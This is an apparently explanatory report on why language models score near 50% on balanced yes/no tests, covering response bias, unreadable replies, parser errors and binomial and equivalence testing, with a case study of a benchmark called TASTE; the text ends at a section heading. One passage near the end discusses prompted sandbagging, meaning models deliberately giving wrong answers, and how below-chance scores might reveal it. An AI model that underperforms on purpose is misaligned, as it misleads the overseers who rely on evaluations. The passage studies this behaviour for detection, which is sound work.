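# Interpreting near-chance scores on balanced yes/no tests of language models

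## What a score near 50% can mean

A balanced binary task has two possible answers, each correct for half of the items. For language models the answers are usually yes and no, and the model might have to judge whether a conclusion follows from some premises or whether a sum is correct. The chance level is the score expected from answering without looking at the items, which here is 50%.

A score near 50% can mean that the model cannot do the task. But a model that can do the task may also score near 50% because it favours one answer or because the scorer cannot read its replies. These problems have different fixes, so it is worth identifying the cause before trying a larger model.

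### How a yes/no test works

An evaluator starts with a list of items, their correct answers, and a template that turns each item into a prompt, the text the model receives. For example, in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave models a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, asked whether the conclusion follows, and told them to reply with exactly one word, YES or NO.

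The model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a number, the logit, which is higher the better that token would continue the text so far. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose yes has a logit of 2, no has a logit of 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability. Yes then has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. The formula is undefined at T = 0, where by convention the program takes the most probable token. At any higher temperature, it draws a token at random, weighted by the probabilities. Choosing tokens this way is called decoding, and the program does it one token at a time until the reply ends.

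Evaluators like temperature 0 because it makes a run easier to repeat, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that identical inputs can still produce different outputs. Temperature 0 also isn't always available. According to Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects every value except 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators can't avoid random sampling with these models, so they should run the test more than once.

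The evaluator also decides whether the model may reason in writing before it answers, which can determine the result. In the test by Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3 0.6B, a small open model, scored exactly 50% when it had to answer at once and 90.2% when it had 2,048 tokens for reasoning. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", and switched reasoning off wherever a model allowed it. Their scores describe direct answers, and a model that fails on these inferences may well manage them if allowed to reason first.

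The model returns text, and a parser, usually a few lines of code, has to turn it into yes or no. Hasan and colleagues took the first answer token and labeled anything other than Yes or No "uncertain". Other parsers search the whole reply for a pattern such as "The answer is" and take the next word. In lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for running such tests, parsing happens between the raw response and the scorer, according to its *Concepts & Architecture*, so an evaluator can change the parser and rescore old replies without running the model again.

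The scorer then compares each answer with the correct one. The usual result is headline accuracy, the share of all items answered correctly, with unreadable replies counted as wrong.

Some evaluators compare the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers instead of reading the text it generates. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) describes two ways to do this. One compares the probabilities of the complete answer strings, and the other compares only those of the first tokens at which the answers differ. Both conveniently give every item a valid answer, but they hide the cases in which the model would have written something else.

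### Why test makers balance the answers

If 97 of every 100 items have the answer no, a program that always prints "no" scores 97% without processing the questions. On a balanced set, the same program scores 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

The chance level is 50% for accuracy but not for every measure. F1, a common alternative, combines the share of yes answers that are correct with the share of yes items that were answered yes. *M-ArtAgent* (2026), which uses a 50:50 test of artistic influence, calculates that a program that always answers yes gets an F1 of 66.7% on that test. A reader who takes 50% as the chance level for F1 would mistake that score for skill.

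A test can also be balanced overall but unbalanced within topics. Suppose a test covers two topics equally, and yes is correct for 80% of the items on one topic and 20% on the other. Yes is correct for half the items overall, but a model that recognises only the topic can score 80% by answering yes to every item on the first and no to every item on the second. The benchmark in *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) avoids this by drawing equally from yes and no items within each of its 15 families of questions.

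Even when the answers are balanced, the wording may give them away. *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deduction with three roughly balanced answers, reports that a simple rule using only surface text gets 71.8% right, mostly because items with the answer "uncertain" share few words with the paragraph they refer to. A score well above chance therefore doesn't prove that a model is reasoning. Balancing a yes/no test also controls only how often yes is correct. The model may still answer yes more or less often than that, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting scores near 50%.

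### Five possible causes

Weak reasoning is the obvious candidate: in the given set-up, the model does not work out which answer is correct. Llama 3.1 8B looks like this in the results of Hasan and colleagues. They split their items into four groups, by whether the inference was valid and whether the question contained a negation, and the model got between 44% and 54% right in each. It showed almost no preference for yes or no. (About 14% of its replies were unreadable, which pulls all four figures down somewhat.)

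Response bias is a tendency to give one answer more often than the other, regardless of which is correct. Qwen3 0.6B scored 54.8% on the same test, a little better than Llama, but unlike Llama it answered yes to nearly everything. It got 99.7% and 87.8% right in the two groups where yes was correct, and 16.0% and 3.0% right in the two where no was correct.

A model may also fail to follow the answer instruction and reply with neither permitted answer. This can happen with larger models too. Villuri and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model and found that 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. It scored 84.8%, while the 4-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 93.2%.

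Sometimes the reply is fine but the parser misses the answer in it. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists how often pattern matching found no answer in replies to multiple-choice tests. On one set of school science questions, the rate was 98.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM model and 0.0% for the 9-billion-parameter model of the same family. The rate alone doesn't show whether the small model wrote nonsense or gave good answers in an unexpected form, so somebody has to read the replies to find out.

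The last cause is damage from a forced format. An evaluator may demand a rigid structure, block every token that would break it (constrained decoding), or score only the permitted answers. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of the third method. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked for a forecast, as one of five numbers, of how many readers would get it right. Three Qwen3 models instead began by answering the quoted question with a letter. The researchers scored only the five numbers, which had tiny probabilities, and rescaled those probabilities. The resulting forecasts ranked the items no better than chance. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the forecasts carried some information, but not much.

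Researchers do not agree on how much of the loss comes from blocking tokens. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute most of the loss in open models to asking for a format in the prompt, and find little or no loss in most of the recent closed models they tested. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) find that blocking does no harm, and often helps, when the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Both results suggest that the instructions cause more of the loss than the decoder does.

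These causes can occur together, and one may hide another. Hasan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 7B gave no readable answer 61.5% of the time and scored 20.2% overall. On the items it did answer, its accuracy was only about 52%, and it was almost never right when the correct answer was "no". With a perfect parser, the researchers would quite possibly have found that the model answers "yes" to everything.

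### Four models with the same score

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 500 with the answer yes and 500 with the answer no. Four hypothetical models, all run at temperature 0, each get exactly 500 right.

| Model | Yes answers | No answers | Unreadable | Correct | Headline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 50% |
| B | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 50% |
| C | 300 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 50% |
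| D | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 50% |

Model A answers at random. It gets 250 of the yes items and 250 of the no items right, which is the average result of flipping a coin for each item.

Model C performs well above chance when its answers are readable, and its 50% score is a coincidence. It got 500 of its 600 readable answers right (83.3%), but its other 400 outputs had no readable answer and earned no credit. A guesser with 600 readable answers would get about 300 right and score 30%. The problem is easy to spot from the validity rate, the share of outputs with a readable answer, which is 60% for Model C and 100% for the other three models.

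Models B and D both answer yes to everything. Their output is identical, word for word, so no count of answers can separate them, however clever the statistic. The difference lies in the probabilities behind the word. Both models give yes more than 50% on every item, which is why yes always wins. Now count the items on which the probability of yes is above 90%:

| Model | Yes items above 90% | No items above 90% | Correct if yes requires more than 90% |
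|---|---|---|---|
| B | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 250 + 250 = 500 |
| D | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 400 + 400 = 800 |

Model B's probability of yes is unrelated to the correct answer. Model D gives yes a higher probability when yes is correct, but all its probabilities are above the usual 50% cut-off, so it always answers yes. With a 90% cut-off, it scores 80%.

Qwen3 0.6B is a real example of Model D. It answered YES to all 1,200 items in the logic test of Villuri and colleagues, and half of those answers were wrong. The researchers also measured its logit margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. The yes item had the higher margin in 89% of all pairs of one yes item and one no item, compared with 50% expected by chance. Moving the cut-off, a single number that they fitted on other items, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%.

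The same small model comes close to Model B on another of their tasks, where it has to check an ant's final position on a grid after four to six moves. It again answered YES every time, but here the figure for pairs was only 54%. So "always answers yes" describes a model's output on a task but doesn't show what the model has worked out.

An outside evaluator cannot always see the probabilities behind a model's answer. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Without them, the evaluator cannot tell Models B and D apart at temperature 0. Where the interface allows a higher temperature, asking each question many times is a rough substitute, since Model D would then answer "no" more often on items where "no" is correct. This fails if the probability of "yes" is so close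 to 100% that "no" almost never appears.

### What to do next in each case

The remedy for Models A and B is to use a better model or let the same model reason in writing. Moving Model B's cut-off wouldn't improve its accuracy, and would make the problem harder to see because the answers would look balanced. With the cut-off at 90%, the model would answer yes 500 times and no 500 times, and still get 500 right.

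Moving the threshold is a simple fix for Model D that can raise accuracy a lot, so replacing the model is unnecessary. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) estimated each model's average preference for yes and no on 100 items and subtracted it on the rest. On a balanced set of reading questions, this raised the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. The instruction-tuned version, which was less biased and already at 86.6%, gained 2.1 points. Villuri and colleagues got almost the same correction by changing only the prompt. Qwen3 0.6B scored 81.4% when they put four worked examples before the question.

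The evaluator needs to read a sample of Model C's 400 lost replies. If they contain clear answers, such as "The conclusion holds" where the parser looked for "yes", the evaluator can fix the parser and rescore the stored text. If they contain no answer, the evaluator has to change the instruction or the format and run the model again, preferably with the reasoning first and the one-word answer at the end.

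## Testing whether a score differs from chance

A model that guesses will rarely score exactly 50%, just as 1,000 coin flips rarely give exactly 500 heads. So before looking for a cause, an evaluator needs to know whether the score differs from 50% by more than luck would explain, and whether the test has enough items to reveal a difference.

### The binomial test

If a model guesses independently on each of n items, the probability of getting exactly k right is C(n, k) / 2^n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The binomial test adds up these probabilities for the observed score and all more extreme ones. For a score above 50%:

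p = 2 × Σ C(n, i) / 2^n, summed from i = k to n

The factor of 2 accounts for scores equally far below 50%. By convention, a result is statistically significant if p is below 0.05. On 1,000 items, 530 correct answers give a p of about 0.06, which isn't quite significant. The smallest significant score above 50% is 532 correct.

A good approximation is that 95% of guessers land within this range:

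50% ± 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

A model that guesses at random on a balanced yes/no test will score within 3.1 points of 50% about 95% of the time if the test has 1,000 items, and within 6.9 points if it has 200. A score of 55% is therefore significantly different from chance on the larger test but not on the smaller one.

It also helps to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the observed score s, using s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n). For 53% on 1,000 items, the interval runs from 49.9% to 56.1%. The model may be guessing, or its true accuracy may be several points above chance.

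### How many items a test needs

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 53%, meaning that it would score 53% on an unlimited supply of similar items. On a test of 1,000 items, it would get a significant result only about 46% of the time. This percentage is the test's power, and evaluators usually aim for at least 80%. The number of items needed for 80% power at a true accuracy of a is about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a))) / (a − 0.5)]²

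For a = 0.53, this gives about 2,200 items. Halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples the number.

A non-significant result on a small test is therefore weak evidence of chance performance. With 200 items, the same 53% model would fail to reach significance almost nine times out of ten, and an evaluator who then reported that it "performs at chance" would be wrong each time.

To support that claim, the evaluator can use an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the evaluator decides how far from 50% still counts as chance for practical purposes. Suppose the margin is 3 points. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true accuracy of 47% or less and the other to rule out 53% or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator can conclude that the model's accuracy is within the margin. A simple way to run both tests is to check whether the 90% interval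 around the score, which uses 1.645 in place of 1.96, lies entirely between 47% and 53%.

A model that gets 500 of 1,000 items right has an interval of 47.4% to 52.6% and passes. A model that gets 510 right has an interval of 48.4% to 53.6% and fails, even though 51% isn't significantly different from 50%, so the right conclusion is that the test was too small. Only scores from 497 to 503 pass on 1,000 items, and a model guessing at random would score in that range just 18% of the time.

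| Difference from 50% | Items needed to detect it | Items needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19,600 | 21,400 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 5,400 |
| 3 points | 2,200 | 2,400 |
| 5 points | 780 | 860 |
| 10 points | 190 | 210 |

Both columns assume 80% power, and the last one assumes that the model really is at 50%.

### When guessing does not mean 50% ± 3 points

The binomial test treats each item as an independent coin flip, which is wrong for a model that favours one answer. A model that answers yes to every item scores exactly 50% on a balanced set, so the ±3.1-point margin doesn't apply to it.

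If a model answers yes to y of N balanced items without using any information about them, the standard deviation of its number of correct answers is √(y(N − y) / (N − 1)). On 1,000 items, this is 15.8 for a model that says yes half the time, which matches the standard deviation used in the binomial test. It falls to 9.5 for a model that says yes 900 times and to zero for one that always says yes.

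The choice of test can change the conclusion. Suppose a model says yes to 463 of 500 yes items and to 437 of 500 no items. It gets 526 right, and the binomial test gives a p of about 0.11. But a model that gave 900 yes answers with no information about which items were which would rarely score so far from 500. Fisher's exact test, which checks whether yes answers are more common on yes items while holding the number of yes answers fixed, gives a p of about 0.008. It detects that the model has some information about the answers, which the binomial test misses.

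Equivalence tests have a related weakness, because passing one only shows that a model's accuracy is close to 50%. A model that always says yes passes easily on a large balanced set. Qwen3 0.6B would have passed on the logic test where it answered YES 1,200 times, even though its logits separated yes items from no items quite well.

If unreadable answers count as wrong, the chance level falls from 50% to half the validity rate, which is the share of answers that can be read. In the test by Hasan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 7B scored 20.2%, close to the roughly 19% that a guesser with the same validity rate would have scored.

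Some tests pair each yes item with a matching no item and give credit only if the model gets both right. A guesser who flips a fair coin for each item scores 25% on such a test, so 40% is well above chance. A guesser who says yes with probability b scores b(1 − b), which is 9% when b is 0.9 and zero when b is 1.

### Items and runs that are not independent

Many tests fill a few templates with different names or numbers. If a model misunderstands a template, it may get every item built from it wrong, so 20 such items tell the evaluator less than 20 unrelated ones. A standard correction computes an effective number of items:

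n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of items per template, and ρ measures how strongly results on the same template are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong). For 1,000 items, 20 from each of 50 templates, with ρ = 0.2, the effective number of items is 208, and the range for guessers widens from ±3.1 to ±6.8 points. At ρ = 1, the range would be ±13.9 points.

The evaluator can use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty without knowing ρ in advance. Each repetition draws 50 templates at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and computes the score on all their items. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. The bootstrap should draw whole templates, because drawing single items would bring back the false assumption of independence.

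Scores can also vary between runs of the same test. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each combination of model, reasoning strategy and task 30 times. On a question-answering task, the best strategy beat its closest competitor in only 77% of paired runs, so someone who ran each strategy once would have had roughly a one in four chance of not seeing the better one win. In the combinations the researchers checked, scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more.

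Averaging several runs reduces this noise but doesn't add new items. Running 200 items five times produces 1,000 answers, but using 1,000 in the formula can make the range too narrow. If the model gives the same answer each time, the last four runs add no information, and the range is still ±6.9 points. The safe method is to average the runs for each item first, then compute the uncertainty from the differences between items.

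### A current case: 60% on 92 pairs

In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. A model predicts which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher scored higher, so chance is 50%. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels about 77% of the time, which serves as the estimate of expert performance.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, which Baig and colleagues describe as narrowly above chance. They queried each pair four times, in both orders and with and without the question that had prompted the proposals, and averaged the four probabilities into one verdict. Averaging reduces the effect of order and wording, but the sample is still 92 pairs.

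The range for guessers on 92 pairs is 39.8% to 60.2%. The published breakdown of Fable 5's results implies 55.5 correct verdicts, or 60.3%, with half credit for a tie. In the exact binomial test, 55 correct verdicts give a p of 0.08 and 56 give 0.048, so one more correct verdict is enough to make the result significant. Fable 5 also refused some queries, and the researchers filled the gaps by a fixed rule that allowed substitutes such as an answer at lower reasoning effort or from another model. This affected 9 of its 184 combinations of pair and prompt version. The substitutions are reasonable, but the result is so close to the threshold that a few of them could change whether it is significant.

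The number of models matters even more. Each test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of a false positive, so if 19 models guess independently, the chance that at least one looks significant is roughly 60%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. A model would then need 61 of 92 answers right (66%) to differ significantly from chance, and none came close to that score.

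If all 19 models were guessing, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points across the group. The actual scores ranged from 41% to 60%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. The comparison is rough because models that read the same pairs tend to make the same mistakes, but guessing alone could produce a spread like this.

The pairs aren't independent either. They draw on only 50 proposals, four of which appear in ten pairs each, so how a model judges those four affects 40 of the 92 pairs. When the researchers removed these 40 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 56% to 40%. Fable 5's rose slightly to 62%, which is within the range of 36% to 64% expected from guessing on the remaining 52 pairs.

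The best evidence that Fable 5 has some skill comes from another experiment, in which its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum. When it scored proposals one at a time, its score rose from 46% to 58%. Luck is a less likely explanation for two similar increases than for one. But both experiments used the same labels, and Fable 5 was the only one of several models to improve in both, so luck may still explain part of the increase. A proper test of the increase, such as McNemar's test, would use only the pairs on which the two effort levels disagreed.

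A test with 92 pairs would detect a true accuracy of 60% less than half the time, and it reaches 80% power only at a true accuracy of about 65%. It is too small to show that any model is within 5 points of chance, but it does support the finding that models fall short of experts. The researchers' estimate of expert agreement ranged from 70% to 82%, depending on which overlapping pairs they kept. Even a model with a true accuracy of 70% would get 55 or fewer pairs right only about 2% of the time. That figure is somewhat too low because the pairs overlap, but the evidence that models fall short of experts is still much stronger than the evidence that Fable 5 beats chance.

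The same limits apply to low scores. A model's score is significantly below chance only if it gets 36 or fewer of the 92 pairs right (about 39%), and the threshold is lower for the lowest of several models. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%, which is an ordinary result for the lowest of 19 models that are all guessing.

### Scores reliably below 50%

If all the answers can be read as yes or no, a score of 20% on 1,000 balanced items is as informative as 80%, since reversing the answers would give a score of 80%. Something in the process links the model's answers to the correct ones, but in reverse.

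The most mundane explanation is an error in the test, so it is worth checking first. The labels may be swapped, or the prompt may ask whether a statement is false while the answer key records whether it is true. A parser that searches for "correct" will also find it inside "incorrect". If a share e of the labels is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the model's own mistakes, a model with a true accuracy of a will score

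a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Swapping every yes/no label turns a score of 80% into 20%, but swapping half of them, perhaps by merging two files that used opposite codes, gives every model a score of about 50%, however good it is. An evaluator who sees both strong and weak models score near chance should check a few dozen labels by hand.

If the test is sound, the model may be relying on a cue that favors the wrong answer. This probably happened in part of *TASTE*. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same research question, and 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% on these pairs when they could see the question. Four models got only 4 right. Such a small sample is weak evidence about any single model, and the 16 low scores aren't independent because all the models judged the same pairs. But the models' written justifications suggested that they often focused on how well a proposal answered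 the question, which the instructions told them not to do. Baig and colleagues tested this explanation by hiding the question, which raised the scores of five models on these pairs by 17 points on average and left their average on the other pairs unchanged.

A below-chance score may also suggest that a model is deliberately giving wrong answers. Clinical psychologists use this reasoning to detect people who fake memory problems, because someone who scores well below chance on a two-choice test must know many of the answers to avoid them. Cacioli (2026) warns in *Below-Chance Blindness* that the inference is weaker for language models, because quirks of the answer options or of decoding may also push their scores below chance.

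A score that isn't below chance doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance either. Cacioli told three small models to underperform on ten-option questions, where chance is 10%, and none scored significantly below that in any of four subjects. Llama 3 8B instead chose the middle options more often. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options and the preference remained. The model was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was fifth and 4.3% of the time when it was first. The main planned test of this positional explanation was inconclusive, and only Llama 3 8B showed the pattern.

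## Counting invalid and unreadable answers

Headline accuracy counts unreadable replies as wrong, but using a different scoring rule can change a score by tens of points. To choose a rule sensibly, an evaluator first needs to know how many replies are unreadable and why.

Two figures describe the situation: the validity rate, and the valid-only accuracy, which is the share of correct answers among the readable ones. Multiplied together, they give the usual score:

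headline accuracy = validity rate × valid-only accuracy

Headline accuracy always equals the share of answers that are readable times the accuracy on those readable answers, because (readable / all) × (correct / readable) = correct / all. For Model C from the first section, this gives 60% × 83.3% = 50%. A headline accuracy of 50% could come from a model that answers every item and gets half of them right, one that answers half the items and gets them all right, or anything in between.

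Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. In one task, the model reads a description of a software vulnerability and names the type of weakness behind it. The parser could read only two of the 1,000 replies from Gemma-4 31B, an open model from Google, and both were correct. The benchmark leaves out unreadable replies, so the model scored 100.0%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. When the researchers reran the test with a standardized set-up and a better way of reading replies, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

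### Why replies are unreadable

| Cause | Example | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | Reword the item, or report refusals separately |
| Hedging | "It depends on how you read the second premise." | Ask for the more likely answer |
| Truncation | Reasoning that stops in mid-sentence | Raise the token limit |
| Both answers | "Yes, it follows. Final answer: no." | Keep it invalid and count such cases |
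| Wrong form | "The conclusion holds." | Accept more wordings |
| Parser error | "YES." where the parser rejects the full stop | Fix the parser and rescore |

Answers in the wrong form and parser errors only require rescoring, but truncated answers require a new run. Refusals, hedges and contradictions are part of how the model responds to that prompt, so a better parser won't remove them.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) sorted by hand 1,000 replies to four-option questions from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They found no valid answer in 58 of the replies. Of these, 23 contained contradictions, 15 ran into the 512-token limit, 12 didn't fit the options (such as a calculated result that matched none of them), 6 were refusals, and 2 gave the wrong letter for the option they named.

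When the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, 29 of 250 replies had no valid answer, mostly because they contradicted themselves or were cut off. That fell to 5 of 250 when the prompt asked only for an answer in a fixed form. Evaluators who let a model reason first can therefore expect more unreadable replies.

Truncation can remove most of a test. In *AstroMind*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models interpret spacecraft manoeuvres. They gave DeepSeek-R1 8B, a model that reasons at length, a context window of 4,096 tokens, which had to hold both the prompt and the reply. The model returned an empty reply to 300 of the 399 items, apparently because its reasoning filled the window before it reached an answer. It scored 50.00% both on inferring the purpose of a manoeuvre and on assessing threats, but these scores cover only the items it completed.

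The chance level here isn't 50%, because the questions were open-ended or had four options, so these scores can't be read as guessing the way they could on a balanced yes/no test. They are also a poor measure of performance on the full tasks. The two tasks have 158 items in total, so even if all 99 completed replies came from them, the model got at most 49 right, or 31%. With a limit of 8,192 tokens and a different prompt, it completed 248 items and scored 50.9% and 59.4%. The token limit, the prompt and the set of completed items all changed, so we can't tell which of them raised the second score.

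Settings other than the length limit can also cut replies short. Berriche and colleagues found a benchmark that stopped each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 35B reached a line break while still reasoning, so every reply was empty and it scored 0.0%. Without that stop, and with enough room to finish, it scored 85.9%. When a capable model gives almost no valid answers, a fault of this kind is a more likely cause than a failure to follow instructions.

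### Strict and lenient parsers

A strict parser accepts few wordings, so it rejects some correct answers. One of the benchmarks in the same audit offers several matching rules without specifying which is official. Primus-Merged, an 8-billion-parameter cybersecurity model, scored 0.3% when its whole reply had to equal the correct answer and 80.0% when the same reply only had to begin with it.

How often a strict parser fails to read an answer depends on the model and the task. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, models were prompted to finish with "Final answer:" followed by their answer, and the parser searched for that phrase. On open-ended mathematics, it failed on more than 60% of replies from Llama-3 70B and around 20% from Qwen-3 32B. On multiple-choice questions, many medium-sized and large models had almost no failures.

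The number of points lost to parsing failures isn't proportional to those rates. Llama-3 70B's mathematics score fell by 29.0 points, which implies that a little under half of its unreadable replies contained a correct answer. Qwen-3 32B lost 2.6 points, which implies that roughly one in eight did.

A score can be wrong even when few answers fail to parse. On multiple-choice questions, parsing failures lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by only 0.5 points, but it lost another 23.3 points because the text the parser extracted didn't exactly match the correct answer. The same thing happens in a yes/no test if the parser extracts "yes, it follows" and the scorer compares it with "yes".

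A lenient parser makes the opposite mistake and finds answers that the model never gave. When GPT-5.4 took one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, every request failed because the benchmark set a token limit below the interface's minimum. The parser found answer letters in the error messages and gave the model 0.3%. With a valid token limit, the model scored 81.4%. In another benchmark, Primus-Merged explained its answers in prose, and the parser took the first option letter in each explanation. The model's score was 48 points below the median of the unaffected models.

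A parser can misread answers to yes/no tests because "no", unlike "yes", is common in ordinary sentences. Suppose a model writes "There is no premise that blocks this, so yes." A parser that takes the first match records this as a no. Taking the last match fixes that reply but fails on "Yes, because no premise contradicts it." A parser that ignores word boundaries will also find "no" inside "know" and "cannot".

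These errors mostly turn yes into no, so they don't cancel out. Suppose a model is right on 400 of 500 yes items and 400 of 500 no items, and the parser misreads 30% of its yes replies as no. The model now appears to get 280 yes items and 430 no items right. Its score falls from 80% to 71%, and the model seems to prefer no. The validity rate is still 100%, so checking it won't reveal the errors.

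Some evaluators use a second language model to extract the answer, which handles free text better but makes its own errors. Molfese and colleagues tested xFinder, a family of models built for this. Given 1,000 replies whose final answer contradicted their reasoning, the larger xFinder model marked only 1.9% as having no valid answer. It also sometimes solved the question itself, so a score can partly reflect the extractor's knowledge instead of the tested model's. When given text that listed the options and stated that one was correct without identifying it, the extractor named an option 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those choices were right, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

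The simplest precaution is to ask for the answer on a marked last line, read only that line, and treat any reply without that line as unreadable until a person has checked it.

### Auditing a parser by hand

In the study by Molfese and colleagues, four people read each question, its options and the whole reply, then recorded the intended answer or why there wasn't one. They didn't see the model's name or the correct answer, since a reader who knows that the answer is yes may find a yes in a vague reply. Each person read 400 replies, including 200 that all four read, and they almost always agreed on the shared ones.

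Pattern matching agreed well with these readers when the prompt required a fixed form, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.98. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Kappa fell to 0.84 when the models reasoned first. An audit of short replies is therefore weak evidence of how the parser will handle long ones.

Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to read and grade replies in their standardized set-up. They checked 80 of its decisions at random and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 3.7%. A random sample contains few difficult cases. They then checked 120 difficult cases, half in which GPT-5.4 had found no answer and half in which its reading differed from the result of a simple pattern search. GPT-5.4 was right in 113 of them (94.2%).

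It also matters whether the sample includes replies marked correct. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, reviewed 1,280 items and agreed with their extractor on 98.7%. For most benchmarks, they read only items the extractor had marked wrong or unreadable. This is a good way to find answers that were wrongly denied credit, but it can't detect undeserved credit.

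For a yes/no test, a reasonable plan is to draw equal samples from the replies the parser read as yes, those it read as no, and those it couldn't read. Here is an invented example with 50 replies from each group:

| Parser's reading | All replies | Sample: really yes | Sample: really no | Sample: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 520 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 280 | 8 | 40 | 2 |
| Unreadable | 200 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

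The groups differ in size, so the evaluator has to weight the results. Each sampled reply from the "no" group represents 280 / 50 = 5.6 replies, and each unreadable one represents 4. This gives an estimated 520 + 8 × 5.6 + 20 × 4, or about 645, real yes answers. The same calculation gives 264 no answers and 91 replies without an answer. The true validity rate is about 91%, not 80%, and the parser was both too strict and too lenient. After fixing it, the evaluator should check it on new replies, since rules written to fit one sample will do well on that sample.

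### Three scoring rules and two bounds

Even with a working parser, some replies will have no answer. The three common ways to score them are to count them as wrong, exclude them, or give them half credit, which is what a coin flip would earn on average. The table applies all three to Model C and to two guessers on a test of 1,000 items.

| Model | Readable | Correct | Count as wrong | Exclude | Half credit | Upper bound |
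|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 600 | 500 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Guesser 1 | 600 | 300 | 30.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Guesser 2 | 980 | 490 | 49.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |

Counting unreadable replies as wrong makes sense for someone who wants to use the model in a program, where a reply without an answer is useless. It measures reasoning poorly, since the two guessers score 19 points apart even though neither has any skill.

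Excluding invalid and unreadable answers measures how often the model is right when it answers. This treats the guessers equally, but it can give a model a perfect score based on only two replies, as happened with Gemma-4.

Half credit also keeps the chance level at 50%. With v for the validity rate and a for the valid-only accuracy, the score is

half-credit score = 50% + v × (a − 50%)

so unreadable replies pull the score towards 50%. This makes the rule dangerous for anyone trying to interpret a near-chance result. A model that produces nothing readable at all scores exactly 50%, the same as a model that answers everything by guessing.

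No rule can recover the missing answers, but an evaluator can calculate how much they could matter. The lowest possible score assumes that every missing answer would have been wrong, and the highest assumes that every one would have been right:

lower bound = v × a
upper bound = v × a + (1 − v)

The lower bound is the headline accuracy. For Model C, the bounds are 50% and 90%. The bounds are always 1 − v apart, however accurate the readable answers are. In the 29-model study, the model with unreadable answers on 61.5% of items has bounds of 20.2% and 81.7%, which rule out very little. Wang and colleagues could score 101,977 of 102,048 replies. They excluded the rest, which barely affected overall accuracy because the bounds are only 0.07 points apart.

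If fewer than half of the replies are readable, the lower bound can't exceed 50%, so even perfect accuracy on the readable replies can't rule out chance performance on the whole test. The bounds also leave out sampling error. Adding the 95% margins from the previous section widens Model C's range to 46.9%–91.9%.

The worst case is often too pessimistic. It counts all 400 of Model C's missing answers as wrong, although coin flips would get about 200 right. An evaluator who assumes that the model would do at least as well as a coin on these items can use the half-credit score of 70% as the lower bound. This assumption is sensible for ordinary items but not for trick questions, on which models may score below chance.

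Reading the replies narrows the range without any such assumption. If 250 of the 400 contain a clear answer and 200 of those are right, Model C has 700 correct answers and 150 missing ones, so the bounds become 70% and 85%.

### When readable items are not typical items

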